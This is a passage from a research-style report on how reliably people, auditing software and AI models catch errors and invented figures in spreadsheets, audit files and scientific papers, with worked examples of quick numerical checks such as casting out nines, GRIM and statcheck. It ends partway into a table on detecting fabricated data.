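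Powell and colleagues believe nearly the opposite, that auditing software is far more effective than unassisted reading. The two teams used different functions of the software, so they disagree less than it seems.

One function of the program Spreadsheet Professional tests each cell against a list of warning signs. In Powell's audit, it raised 62,719 flags, 90% of them on cells with no error, and missed 64% of the cells with errors. Some tests were much better than others. Of the 316 cells flagged for referring to a blank cell, 285 contained a wrong reference.

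The other function maps each worksheet, marking every cell as a label, a number or a formula and showing which formulas are copies. If a row has eleven copied formulas and one typed number, the number stands out. Auditors using the maps found about 44% of the errors in Powell's study, with few false alarms. Aurigemma and Panko did not use the maps. Their spreadsheets were also small and had little repeated structure, so a map would have revealed fewer broken patterns.

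Powell's claim about unassisted reading is only a judgement from experience, because nobody gave the same spreadsheets to a second group without software. The auditors ran the software first and then read the remaining formulas, where they found about 18% of the errors. Powell and colleagues acknowledge that reading would have found more if it had come first. I think maps are worth using on any large spreadsheet, but a clean result from the cell tests is worth very little. Neither can reveal a wrong formula copied correctly across a whole row, because the row's pattern is unbroken.

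### Checking a spreadsheet that an AI built

People increasingly receive spreadsheets that no person wrote. In *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements*, Grossman, Chen and Datuashvili (2026) discuss the "problem of confidence", their term for how to trust a spreadsheet made by someone or something else. They set five requirements: each input has its own cell, formulas do all the calculating, the formulas contain no typed-in numbers, the cells have suitable labels, and the results are accurate.

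Anyone can check the first four by telling Excel to display formulas instead of results. Accuracy is much harder to check. One way is to enter test cases with known answers, but people usually build a spreadsheet for a problem nobody has modelled before, so there are no known answers. Setting every input to 0 or 1 exposes some errors but can't show that the rest of the spreadsheet is right. The other way is to read the formulas, which has the limits described above. Grossman and colleagues could judge accuracy quickly only because their models were tiny and they already had correct versions.

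Grossman and colleagues tested Excel AI, an add-on to ChatGPT running the now well out-of-date GPT-4o model. It handled seven of eight simple problems correctly. The eighth was to find a man's total spending if he buys apples every day for a month. Excel AI invented believable prices and quantities for 30 days and correctly multiplied them to get each day's spending. Grossman and colleagues call this spreadsheet accurate in a narrow sense, but fail it because the daily amounts were typed numbers instead of formulas.

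The total is wrong as well. The cell labelled "Total Spending" shows about $1,352, but the daily amounts add up to $160.09. The cell adds up a further column, which multiplies each day's spending by the number of apples a second time. A check of that column's structure would find only a missing heading, because the column contains only tidy formulas and no typed-in numbers. A reader who considered whether $1,352 is a plausible amount to spend on apples in a month would be more likely to notice the error.

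Two small experiments have observed people working with AI-built spreadsheets. In *TableTalk*, Liang, Kumar and colleagues (2025) asked 20 spreadsheet users to build spreadsheets with two AI agents, programs that carry out a series of actions for the user. One was the researchers' own agent, also called TableTalk, and the other was a more conventional assistant. The tasks were to calculate weighted student grades and a worker's pay, including overtime.

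Participants did very little testing or debugging with either agent. Six other spreadsheet users later compared the resulting spreadsheets and found formula errors in those from both agents. Liang and colleagues conclude that participants relied too much on the AI's formulas. One participant wanted a grade to display correctly and kept describing the desired behaviour to TableTalk instead of opening the formula to see what was wrong.

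The six evaluators also commented on how polished the spreadsheets looked and whether they were correct. For TableTalk, 86% of the 28 comments about polish were positive, compared with only 50% of the 28 about correctness. A neat appearance was therefore a poor guide to whether the formulas were right.

I wouldn't put too much weight on the lack of testing. The researchers deliberately set tasks too long for the 15 minutes allowed and told participants to try the AI before doing anything by hand. Nobody finished. People in a hurry to build something will not spend much time checking it. The study also has no count of the errors participants could have found, so it gives no detection rate.

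Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, tried to make checking easier with an agent, Pista, that pauses after each important step, explains what it did and shows the formula and cells involved. The user can ask questions or correct the step before the agent continues. Sixteen people used both Pista and a version without these features, which made all its changes at once and then summarised them.

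Sessions with Pista revealed an average of 2.12 issues, compared with 1.75 in sessions without it. Across 16 people, that is about 34 issues against 28, so one or two participants could account for the whole difference. Sabouri and colleagues report no significance test for it. The count includes issues that the tool pointed out as well as those that people noticed. Nobody planted the errors, so one condition may also have had more issues to find. Participants completed practically the same share of subtasks with Pista (53%) as without it (50%).

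There is better evidence that Pista helped people understand what the agent had done. When they explained its work aloud, they made an average of 4.38 relevant points, compared with 2.94 for the other version, a statistically significant difference. Many participants also said they trusted Pista more, but this could have a downside, as one of them felt less need to check thoroughly as a result. Most of the 16 participants were graduate students, all were between 21 and 31, and three-quarters used language models often or always, so other office workers might behave differently.

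Newer AI models build better spreadsheets than the models in these studies, but they still make errors. On Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark*, which tests how well AI agents build financial models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest score in October 2026, at 76.67%.

### Language models as inspectors

Language models can also check spreadsheets for errors. Thorne (2025), in *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, gave 20 models a simple profit-and-loss spreadsheet for a computer-chip factory, with 12 seeded errors. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, found all 12, and the worst found 2. The average was 8, or 67%, which is close to the human average, although people were not tested on this spreadsheet.

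The models did much worse on a harder task, in which a set of formulas for classifying triangles contained four logic errors. Thorne awarded one point for detecting each error and one for fixing it. The highest score was 3 out of 8. No model detected that two of the formulas returned the wrong side of the triangle.

On the factory spreadsheet, the stronger models were good at finding wrong formula references, but many models missed a unit price of 50 that should have been 500. Panko's table shows the opposite for people, who find slips more easily than formula errors. This difference may not be reliable, because each model attempted each task only once, and all of these models are now obsolete. If it is, pairing a person with a model would work well, because pooling works best when readers miss different things.

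*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) includes debugging tasks in large business workbooks. On SpreadsheetBench's March leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12% on these tasks and GPT-5.2 scored 8%. The tasks require repairing errors as well as finding them, so these scores are not detection rates.

Tracelight, a company that sells an AI tool for spreadsheets, has tested detection alone. It planted 480 errors in 80 Excel workbooks of about 156,000 cells each. Its own tool found 68% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.8 found 37% and GPT-5.5 found 31%. The company had an obvious interest in its own tool scoring well, but the other two results suggest that six errors in a very large workbook are much harder for a general-purpose model to find than 12 in a small one.

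*Can a large language model quality control a health economic model* (2026) gives the most detail on what a recent language model misses. The researchers planted faults in models of the costs and benefits of medical treatments and had a general-purpose language model review them. It found most of the faults but missed 14, each in a cell with a valid formula that returned a believable number. Some of these cells had a value that could be shown wrong only by checking the source document, some had a wrong unit or label, and some referred to the wrong cell.

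Pooling several reviews helped here too. In a denser test with 72 faults, the model found 33 (46%) when a fault counted only if most of the reviews flagged it. When one review was enough, it found 51 (71%), with seven false alarms. No review found the other 21. The researchers expect the model to catch more if it is given the source documents, but they still want a person to check the result.

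## Can expert reviewers spot wrong or invented figures in a report?

Expert reviewers miss most of the errors in a written report, and they can seldom recognise invented data without seeing the records behind it. They also have less to check in a report than in a spreadsheet, because a report shows averages and percentages without the formulas and data that produced them. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on financial auditors and on peer reviewers, the scientists who advise a journal on whether to publish a paper.

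### Errors planted in medical papers

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, tested reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. They inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomised trials, which assign participants to groups by chance. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 of the experiment's 607 reviewers assessed each paper. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%, in the first paper. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) later reported averages of 2.71 and 3.0 for the other two.

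In two studies from 1998, reviewers missed most of the flaws in a test paper. Fiona Godlee and two colleagues introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that the BMJ was about to publish. The 221 reviewers who replied commented on an average of two. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a difference. At *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, Baxt and colleagues gave reviewers a fictitious paper, and the reviewers missed two-thirds of its major errors.

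Most of these errors concerned method, so the studies are only indirect evidence of how well reviewers spot wrong numbers. BMJ reviewers most often found biased randomisation, meaning that the researchers had not really left the choice of group to chance. Noticing this flaw requires knowing how to run a trial, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal it. Someone who is good at finding such flaws may still overlook a percentage that doesn't match the figures in its table.

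The counts may also understate what reviewers noticed. A review is advice to an editor, and Schroter and colleagues suspect that some reviewers stopped listing errors once they had enough to justify rejecting the paper. Reviewers without training reported an average of only 2.13 major errors in the second paper, fewer than half of those present, yet 76% of them correctly recommended rejection.

Training helped reviewers find slightly more errors, but the benefit faded. After the first paper, one group attended a one-day workshop and another received a self-teaching package. On the second paper, these groups found an average of 2.96 and 3.14 major errors, about one more than the untrained group. Some six months later the gap had narrowed, and it was no longer statistically significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for each group's initial performance. Most participants had expected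 more from the training, including 81% of those who answered a question about the workshop. A meta-analysis, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, pooled four trials of training, feedback and mentoring with 616 reviewers and found no effect on the quality of their reports, though results varied a lot between trials.

### Numbers that contradict each other

Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) came much closer to testing wrong numbers in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, and their readers did far worse. They used a published report on stem-cell treatment for heart failure that already contained 39 discrepancies, meaning statements or results that can't all be true.

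Many of the discrepancies could be found with simple arithmetic. The report listed a certain lesion in 18.1% of a group of 200 patients. Each patient is 0.5% of the group, so the figure could be 18.0% or 18.5% but not 18.1%. A measure of oxygen use fell from 1,546 to 1,539, a change of −7, but the table gave the change as −29.3.

Cole and colleagues asked 260 readers in seven countries, from medical students to professors, to examine the tables and figures for discrepancies. On average, each reader found 4.7% of the discrepancies, or fewer than two, and 62% of readers found none. Only 18% of readers spotted the most noticeable discrepancy. Nobody noticed that the figures implied a patient with a heart-failure class of −24.8, on a scale with no negative values.

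The detection rate may have been low partly because many readers didn't do what the researchers had asked. Only 30% described looking for discrepancies in both main tables, and many said they had been comparing the treatment groups or thinking about the conclusions. Half of the readers were medical students, but even readers who had published research and spent at least the typical 20 minutes on the task found only 11.5% of the discrepancies. The experiment used a single report, which the researchers chose because it had so many discrepancies, so 4.7% is not a general detection rate. The researchers also didn't give a false alarm rate.

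People who had practised this kind of checking did much better. In *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* (Cole, Nowbar and colleagues, 2015), three scientists each read 100 trial reports, typically spending 23 minutes on each. They then judged their findings with a senior colleague, and the team agreed on 479 discrepancies. Based on the published overlaps, the three readers each found 46% of these on average. This is an upper limit on their detection rate, because the list leaves out anything the whole team missed. Of the discrepancies, 62% were each spotted by only one of the three, so a single careful reader would have missed many of them.

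The same experiment tested whether contradictions in a report are a sign of more serious problems. Journals had retracted 50 of the 100 reports, for reasons that included misconduct and honest error, and the three scientists didn't know which ones. They found at least one discrepancy in 84% of the retracted reports and 48% of the others. A reader who flagged every report with three or more discrepancies would have caught 70% of the retracted ones, with a false alarm rate of 34%.

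That rule works much less well where bad reports are rare. If 5% of trial reports deserved retraction, only about one in ten flagged reports would deserve it. Cole and colleagues therefore think a journal should respond to discrepancies by asking for the raw data rather than dismissing the report.

### How well auditors check each other's figures

Researchers have tested whether financial auditors notice numerical errors planted in working papers, the files in which auditors record their tests and calculations and which a colleague then reviews. Gold, Gronewold and Salterio (2010) summarise this research in *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator* and conclude that reviewers rarely find more than half of the planted errors, even in highly simplified experiments.

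The research distinguishes mechanical errors, where an auditor miscalculates a number or copies it wrongly from elsewhere in the file, from conceptual errors, where the auditor misapplies a test or misreads its result. Managers find more conceptual errors than the seniors who rank below them, but fewer mechanical errors. Junior staff find the most mechanical errors.

Recent practice at the task may explain this pattern. In Carrasco (2016), junior auditors who had prepared basic audit work before reviewing found more seeded mechanical errors than those who only reviewed. A partner who hasn't added up a schedule of invoices in ten years may therefore be poorly suited to checking one.

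Industry knowledge also helps reviewers find errors. In *Error detection by industry-specialized teams during sequential audit review*, Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002) found that auditors were ineffective outside their specialisation. According to Gold and colleagues' summary of the experiment, reviewers who specialised in an industry found 75% of the errors common in its working papers. Similarly, people with accounting expertise find more spreadsheet errors than other readers do.

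Auditors' confidence in their reviews does not reliably indicate whether they have missed errors. *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) describes an experiment in which junior and senior auditors were equally overconfident in their judgements about both mechanical and conceptual errors.

An auditor may also notice an error and keep quiet. Gold and colleagues gave more than 190 auditors a scenario in which they discovered an error after the official review ended. When the error was mechanical, the auditors were less willing to report it if their office tended to blame people for mistakes. They were also less willing to report a colleague's mechanical error than their own. A number left uncorrected after review may therefore contain an error that someone noticed but didn't report.

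### Welcome results get an easier ride

Reviewers' opinion of a paper's main finding can affect how many errors they report. In a 2010 experiment that the European Association of Science Editors summarises in *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, Emerson and colleagues gave 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals a made-up trial report with errors planted in it. Each reviewer received one of two versions, which were the same except that the treatment worked in one and made no difference in the other.

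| | Treatment worked | No difference |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of planted errors found | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Recommended publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Average score for the methods section | 8.24 | 7.53 |

Reviewers found about half as many errors in the version with the positive result, and they rated its methods section higher even though both versions had the same one, word for word. They may have seen no reason to search for errors when they expected or hoped for the result, or they may have looked for grounds to reject the paper when the result disappointed them. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Under either one, a reviewer reporting no errors is weaker evidence that a result is sound when the result is welcome. It isn't strong evidence for an unwelcome result either, since reviewers of the less welcome version found fewer than one error each on average.

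In one experiment, auditors judged whether a client's account balance was reasonable by forming their own expectation of it. Those who saw the client's unaudited figure first favoured explanations and information that supported it. Auditors who formed their expectation without seeing the figure were significantly more likely to identify a material misstatement, an error large enough to matter to users of the accounts. Nurses who check a dose after hearing a colleague's answer face the same problem.

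### Invented data

An invented number doesn't have to contradict anything. For example, someone who makes up an average blood pressure can choose a believable value and use it consistently throughout the report. Professionals can also overlook visible signs of fraud, as senior audit associates often did while testing evidence in the experiment described in *The Invisible Fraud*.

John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, compared what he could detect with and without the underlying records. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) covers 526 trials submitted between February 2017 and March 2020. He had a spreadsheet of each patient's measurements for 153 of them, and only the paper and supporting documents for the other 373. He looked for copied tables and figures, repeated blocks of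 data, impossible values and wrong calculations. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought false data had ruined it.

| Trials | False data found | Zombies |
|---|---|---|
| With patient records | 67 of 153 (44%) | 40 of 153 (26%) |
| Without patient records | 6 of 373 (2%) | 3 of 373 (1%) |
| Submitted before the March 2019 policy change | 12 of 314 (4%) | 8 of 314 (3%) |
| Submitted after it | 61 of 212 (29%) | 35 of 212 (17%) |

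The gap between 44% and 2% exaggerates how much the records helped, because Carlisle didn't choose the 153 trials at random. Until early 2019 he asked for records only when something made him suspicious, such as text copied from another paper or a history of false data from the same authors. The journal then began to request records routinely from seven countries, including China, India, Egypt and Japan, because those countries submitted the most trials. If false data are more common in trials from some of those countries, the group with records would have contained more false data anyway.

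Comparing all submissions before and after the change of policy is fairer, because the result doesn't depend on which trials Carlisle picked. The change raised the share of trials with records from 5% to 65%, and the share of all submissions in which he found false data rose from 4% to 29%. Differences between countries can't explain the rise either. Among trials from mainland China alone, his table shows false data in 4 of 47 before the change and 23 of 49 after it. The quality of submissions could have fallen in 2019, but probably not by enough to produce such a jump.

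Nobody knows which trials contained false data, so Carlisle's percentages are not detection rates, and his false alarm rate is unknown. He decided each case himself, knowing who had written the paper, and he acknowledges that he was quicker to condemn authors who had submitted a zombie trial before. He calls the reliance on his own opinion the most important problem with his study. His "false" category also covers miscalculations as well as invented data, and the journal published two of the trials after their authors had corrected what the editors considered minor, unintentional errors.

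Occasionally, a paper alone contained enough evidence to reveal a fabrication. One reported 32 percentages, each corresponding to an even number of patients. If odd and even numbers were equally likely, that would happen by chance about once in four billion trials. Another reported 23 p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if chance alone were at work, and 21 of them were wrong. But a statistical test of the averages at the start of each trial raised no strong suspicion about 61 of the 73 trials with false data.

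Even the full records didn't make false data obvious. Carlisle spent hours editing one paper before he noticed, at its fourth revision, that sequences of numbers repeated in the spreadsheet. The authors then explained that a medical student had made up the data. The journal published another trial before asking for its records, a spreadsheet of 536 rows and 91 columns. Carlisle spent more than 24 hours analyzing it, and he could see the copied segments only after he sorted the rows by age, height and weight. He would probably have missed fabricated records that contained no repeated numbers.

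Carlisle's counts of trials with false data are slightly inconsistent. He gives 73 in most places but 74 in one, and the rows of his table by country add up to 75. The differences don't affect his conclusion, but they remained in the published paper after peer review.

The editors of *Anaesthesia* later requested records more widely. For nine months in 2023 and 2024, they asked for patient data and statistical code whenever they sent a trial out for peer review (Bramley, 2024, *Ask, and it shall be given you*).

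### AI reviewers

AI systems have found a larger share of planted errors than human reviewers did, but on different papers with different errors. The best system in Litvak's test on ten psychology papers caught 71 of 100 errors, whereas the BMJ reviewers found about 29% of major errors in the first paper they reviewed. Litvak had made the task harder because AI models easily found nearly all of the errors in a first set, so the 71% detection rate depends as much on the choice of errors as on the system's ability.

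In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) report almost the same top result, 71.6%, across eight research fields. Some of their planted errors were altered mathematical expressions, which are closer to wrong numbers than flaws in a trial's design are. Their best system, OpenAIReview, reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of its definitions and claims. This raised the detection of faulty reasoning from 37% with a single request to review the whole paper to 68%. It helped less with the altered mathematics, because an error in one equation is often visible without the rest of the paper.

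AI reviewers vary widely in how many errors they find. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the best system found about 73% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers. Two freely available models adapted for reviewing machine-learning papers found less than 3%, even in machine-learning papers.

Different systems also miss different errors. All of Litvak's systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors, and six models in Nguyen and colleagues' test together caught 83.3%. Running the same model three times didn't help in Litvak's test, so the gain came from combining different systems.

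The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, which are also the type of error people find hardest to see in spreadsheets. For one of them, Litvak had deleted a paper's statement that the authors had reported all their measures and all the participants they excluded. Without that statement, readers can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the one that worked.

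These detection rates don't measure how often the systems object to something correct. Litvak's best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper. Many of the comments that matched no planted error could be right, because the original papers also had flaws. But systems that made more comments generally caught more errors, which could happen simply because they objected more readily.

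A public version of OpenAIReview produced 1,360 reviews of 1,100 papers, and users could vote on its comments. Likes outnumbered dislikes by 1.44 to 1, so about 41% of the votes were negative. Most complaints were about false positives and trivial points. Users chose which comments to vote on, so 41% is not a false alarm rate, but someone who receives 50 comments on a report will still have to work out which ones to believe.

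## Which checks are cheaper than redoing the calculation, and what do they miss?

Some checks can prove a number wrong without anyone redoing the calculation. They follow fixed steps and don't depend on the number looking odd, so they are useful for errors that people overlook, such as the contradictions in the heart-failure trial report. But some wrong numbers pass every check.

### Four checks on one multiplication

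4,567 × 89 is 406,463. Suppose a report gives 406,643, with two neighbouring digits swapped, which is an error of less than 0.05%.

A reader can check the order of magnitude by rounding both numbers down and then both up. The product must lie between 4,500 × 80 = 360,000 and 4,600 × 90 = 414,000, and the wrong result falls within that range. The reader can check the last digit by multiplying the last digits of the two numbers. Since 7 × 9 = 63, the product must end in 3. The wrong result also ends in 3, so it passes both checks.

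*Casting out nines* checks a calculation by comparing remainders on division by 9. No division is needed, because 10, 100, 1,000 and so on are each one more than a multiple of 9, so a number leaves the same remainder as the sum of its digits. Suppose the answer to check is 4,567 × 89 = 406,463. The digits of 4,567 add up to 22, which leaves 4, and those of 89 add up to 17, which leaves 8. 4 × 8 is 32, which leaves 5, so the product must leave 5 too. The digits of 406,463 add up to 23, which leaves 5, so the answer passes. But the check misses digits written in the wrong order, so 406,643 would also pass.

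Checking remainders on division by 11 catches the swap. Powers of 10 are alternately one more and one less than a multiple of 11, so the reader can find a number's remainder by alternately adding and subtracting its digits, starting from the right. For 4,567 this gives 7 − 6 + 5 − 4 = 2, and for 89 it gives 9 − 8 = 1, so the product must leave 2 × 1 = 2. The right answer gives 3 − 6 + 4 − 6 + 0 − 4 = −9, and adding 11 makes 2. The wrong answer gives 3 − 4 + 6 − 6 + 0 − 4 = −5, and adding 11 makes 6. Swapping two different neighbouring digits always changes the remainder, because the digit that was added is now subtracted and the one that was subtracted is now added.

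A wrong result picked at random has a 1 in 9 chance of passing the nines check and a 1 in 11 chance of passing the elevens check. It passes both only if the error is a multiple of 99, a 1 in 99 chance. Adding the last-digit check reduces the chance to 1 in 990.

People don't make errors at random, though, and some common slips always pass a particular check.

| Reported result | Error | Size | Last digit | Nines | Elevens |
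|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 406,643 | Neighbouring digits swapped | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 406,473 | One wrong digit | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 4,064,630 | Extra zero | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 446,063 | Digits two places apart swapped | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 407,453 | Two wrong digits, 990 too high | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

If a reader has time for only two checks, the size check and the elevens check are a good pair. The elevens check catches any single wrong digit, while the nines check misses a 0 swapped for a 9. Checking remainders saves more work over a full recalculation as the numbers get longer. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by hand takes 100 single-digit multiplications, but finding the remainders means adding up only about 40 digits.

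All four checks, like the quick cues people use to reject a sum, rely on the inputs being correct, so they can't detect that an input of 4,567 should have been 4,576.

A few answers are easier to prove right than to find. If a chatbot gives 89 as the square root of 7,921, the reader can confirm it by multiplying 89 by itself. If it gives a set of numbers from a list that should add up to 389, adding them is much quicker than searching the list for a set that works. But the reader has to check every condition, including that each number is on the list.

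### Units and totals

Checking units takes no arithmetic, and it can expose omissions, which spreadsheet readers rarely notice. In the wall-building task, someone who forgets the size of the crew multiplies 3 days by 8 hours a day by $10 per hour per person. The days and hours cancel, leaving dollars per person, but the bid has to be in dollars, so the number of people must be missing. The same check would have caught the spreadsheet that multiplied a man's daily spending by his number of apples, because multiplying dollars by apples doesn't give an amount in dollars.

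Checking units works only if the reader keeps "per person" in the unit instead of shortening it to dollars per hour. It can't reveal a missing 30% markup, because a percentage has no unit. It also can't reveal that a wall is 9 feet tall in the spreadsheet but 6 feet tall in the contractor's instructions, because both heights are in feet.

The rows and columns of a table provide another check. Suppose the walking club's treasurer splits the costs by day, and someone mistypes one figure while copying the finished table.

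| | Friday | Saturday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beds | £434 | £434 | £868 |
| Minibus | £210 | £158 | £395 |
| Food | £0 | £123 | £123 |
| Total | £644 | £742 | £1,386 |

The minibus row adds up to £368, which is £27 less than its total. The Saturday column adds up to £715, also £27 less than its total. The row and column meet at £158, so that figure is probably wrong. Swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of 9, as 27 is. The original was probably £185, with its last two digits swapped by mistake.

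Comparing the sum of the row totals with the sum of the column totals still misses the miscopied food bill, because the treasurer made that mistake before adding anything up. In a live spreadsheet, it would also miss the minibus error, since the totals would change to match it. There, the comparison mainly exposes formulas that leave out a row or a column.

### Averages that cannot exist

Published averages usually come without the underlying data, but readers can still detect some impossible ones. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) introduced a check for averages of whole-number data, such as ratings from 1 to 7. GRIM stands for granularity-related inconsistency of means.

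Suppose 28 people each give a whole-number rating, and a paper reports a mean of 5.19. The ratings must add up to a whole number, but a total of 145 gives a mean of 5.18 and a total of 146 gives 5.21, to two decimal places, so no total gives 5.19. To check a mean this way, a reader multiplies it by the number of people, rounds to the nearest whole number, divides by the number of people and checks whether the result rounds to the reported mean.

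The test becomes less powerful as the sample grows. A mean printed as 5.19 could be anything from 5.185 to 5.195, so for 28 people the total lies in a range 0.01 × 28 = 0.28 wide. The total must be a whole number, and a range that narrow contains one 28% of the time, so 72% of means printed to two decimal places are impossible. For n people, the impossible share is 1 − n/100, which reaches zero at 100 people, so every mean passes in samples of that size or larger.

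With 75 people, the test rules out only 25% of means. But if a paper contained six mistyped means, Brown and Heathers calculate only a 17.8% chance that all six would pass.

Percentages work the same way. A percentage reported to one decimal place can be tested in samples of up to 1,000, so we can tell that 18.1% of 200 patients in the heart-failure trial was impossible.

Brown and Heathers looked for testable averages in 260 recent articles from three leading psychology journals. They discarded 189, mostly because the data were unsuitable or the samples too large. Of the other 71 articles, 36 (51%) contained at least one impossible value, and 16 contained many.

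They then asked for the data behind the 21 articles with the more serious problems. Nine authors cooperated, and all nine articles contained errors. Several gave the wrong sample size, so their means may have been right. GRIM checks the mean and sample size together, so it can't show which is wrong. In another article, an Excel formula had mistakenly included one group's mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread) as two extra data points in the other group.

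In one of the nine cases, Brown and Heathers had also raised a false alarm by misunderstanding how the researchers calculated a score. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes this and other ways in which the test can mislead:

- The data may not be whole numbers. An impossible mean age proves nothing if the researchers recorded ages in decimals.
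- Each person's score may itself be an average. A critic of experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal treated each score as one whole-number rating, when it combined two or three. Some of the "impossible" means were possible after all.
- The reader may have the wrong sample size, for example because some people skipped a question.
- The paper may have dropped a final zero. With 16 people, 3.4 is a possible mean to one decimal place, but 3.40 is impossible.
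- Software may round exact halves differently from the reader.

The last point can decide a case. In a trial with 40 people in each group, one reported mean was 5.67. A total of 227 gives exactly 5.675, which the usual rule rounds up to 5.68. The 2026 paper counts 5.67 as a borderline failure. Brown and Heathers would have passed it because they let exact halves round either way. Their rule is safer, since a reader rarely knows how the number was rounded. The journal later retracted the trial article, but over concerns about its data and p-values.

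A related test, GRIMMER, extends the idea to standard deviations. Suppose ten people give whole-number scores with a mean of 3.00 and a standard deviation of 1.00. The scores add up to 30, and by the usual formula for a sample, which divides by 9, their squares must add up to 99. A whole number and its square are either both odd or both even, so the two sums must be too. Since 30 is even and 99 is odd, no such scores exist. If the researchers divided by 10 instead, however, the squares would add up to 100 and the result would be possible, so GRIMMER needs even more care than GRIM.

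These tests may soon become more common. *An overview of tools for detecting irregularities in reported summary statistics* presents free software for several of them. It also reports that Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, is about to require a set of checks for untrustworthy trials in all of them.

### Recalculating p-values by computer

Some published results include enough information for a reader to recalculate part of them. Psychologists often report a statistical test in a form like "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05". The test statistic, 2.0, measures how strongly the data depart from what chance would produce. The degrees of freedom, 28, reflect the sample size. Together, these two numbers determine the p-value.

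A free program called statcheck checks p-values in thousands of articles at a time. As Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) explain in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, it converts each article to plain text, searches for results in the American Psychological Association's standard format, recalculates the p-values and flags any reported values that don't match. It allows for rounding. A test statistic printed as 2.0 could be anything from 1.95 to 2.05, which corresponds to p-values from .0498 to .0613, so statcheck accepts "p < .05" because it could be correct.

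Nuijten and colleagues ran the program on 30,717 articles from eight psychology journals and found test results in 16,695 of them. Of these, 49.6% had at least one inconsistent p-value, and 12.9% had a gross inconsistency, where the recalculated value fell on the other side of .05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The rates for individual p-values were lower, at 9.7% and 1.4%, because a typical article reported 11 of them.

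Gross inconsistencies were more common in results reported as significant (1.56%) than in the rest (0.97%). This may be because researchers are less likely to recheck a result they expected, much as peer reviewers found fewer errors in a paper with a positive result. Some researchers may also have rounded p-values down on purpose.

A mismatch doesn't show which number is wrong. If someone types 1.203 instead of 12.03 for the test statistic, statcheck reports a gross inconsistency even though the p-value is right.

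Statcheck also misses many inconsistent results. A later postscript to Schmidt (2016), *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, analyses the program's performance on 1,120 results. Statcheck correctly flagged 29 inconsistent results and missed an estimated 27, a detection rate of 52%. It also flagged 19 correct results. That is a false alarm rate of only about 1.8%, but 40% of the flags were wrong because so few of the results were inconsistent. Some false alarms arise because researchers who run many tests may adjust their p-values, which statcheck doesn't take into account.

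Many of the misses are results that statcheck never detects. In Nuijten and colleagues' own comparison, it found only 67.5% of the results that people had extracted by hand, mostly because the others were in tables or had an extra number before the p-value. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker for statistical results*, tested it on 187 short made-up results. It skipped results with a semicolon in place of a comma, square brackets in place of round ones, or an impossible p-value of 3.45. It also misclassified many unfamiliar statistics as chi-square, a common one.

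Böschen wrote a competing program, and the made-up results were not representative of what researchers publish, so they can't be used to estimate a detection rate. But they do show that a typing error can keep statcheck from detecting a result it should flag. An author who gets no warnings should therefore check how many results statcheck found.

### First digits and last digits

Digit tests check a large set of numbers for unusual patterns, so they can't be used to judge a single total. The best-known test uses Benford's law, which gives the share of numbers that begin with the digit d as log₁₀(1 + 1/d). About 30% should begin with 1, 18% with 2 and fewer than 5% with 9.

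Many collections of numbers, such as the populations of towns, roughly follow this pattern. One way to see why is to imagine a town growing at a steady rate. Its population has to double to get from 1,000 to 2,000 but grow by only 11% to get from 9,000 to 10,000, so it spends much longer with a first digit of 1 than 9.

Benford's law does not apply to numbers confined to a narrow range. For example, most adults are between 1 and 2 metres tall, so nearly all their heights in metres begin with 1. Hartgerink (2020), in *Contributions towards understanding and building sustainable science*, says the numbers should also spread over several orders of magnitude, have a true zero and not be cut off at a minimum or maximum. People's preference for round numbers can also distort the pattern of first digits. Genuine data that do not meet these conditions will fail the test.

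If the measurements are precise enough, each last digit should appear about 10% of the time. People who invent data may favour some digits without noticing. But a nurse who rounds blood pressures to the nearest 10 will also produce very uneven last digits, even though the patients are real. Both tests need at least dozens of numbers.

### Can these checks expose invented data?

Hartgerink and three colleagues tested several methods of detecting fabricated data by paying researchers to invent some. They told the participants that they would try to detect the fabrication, and offered a bonus to the three whose data were hardest to identify as fake.

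In the first study, 39 psychology researchers made up averages and standard deviations for four experiments on anchoring, the tendency for a number in a question to pull people's answers towards it. Hartgerink's team compared these with results from 36 laboratories that had run the experiments. In the second study, 28 researchers made up response times for 25 imaginary people doing the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word and take longer if the word spells a different colour. The team compared these with 21 genuine data sets.

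The table shows the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen invented set looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Some methods have a range because the team applied them to several sets of figures.

| Study and method | AUC | Invented sets flagged | Genuine sets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
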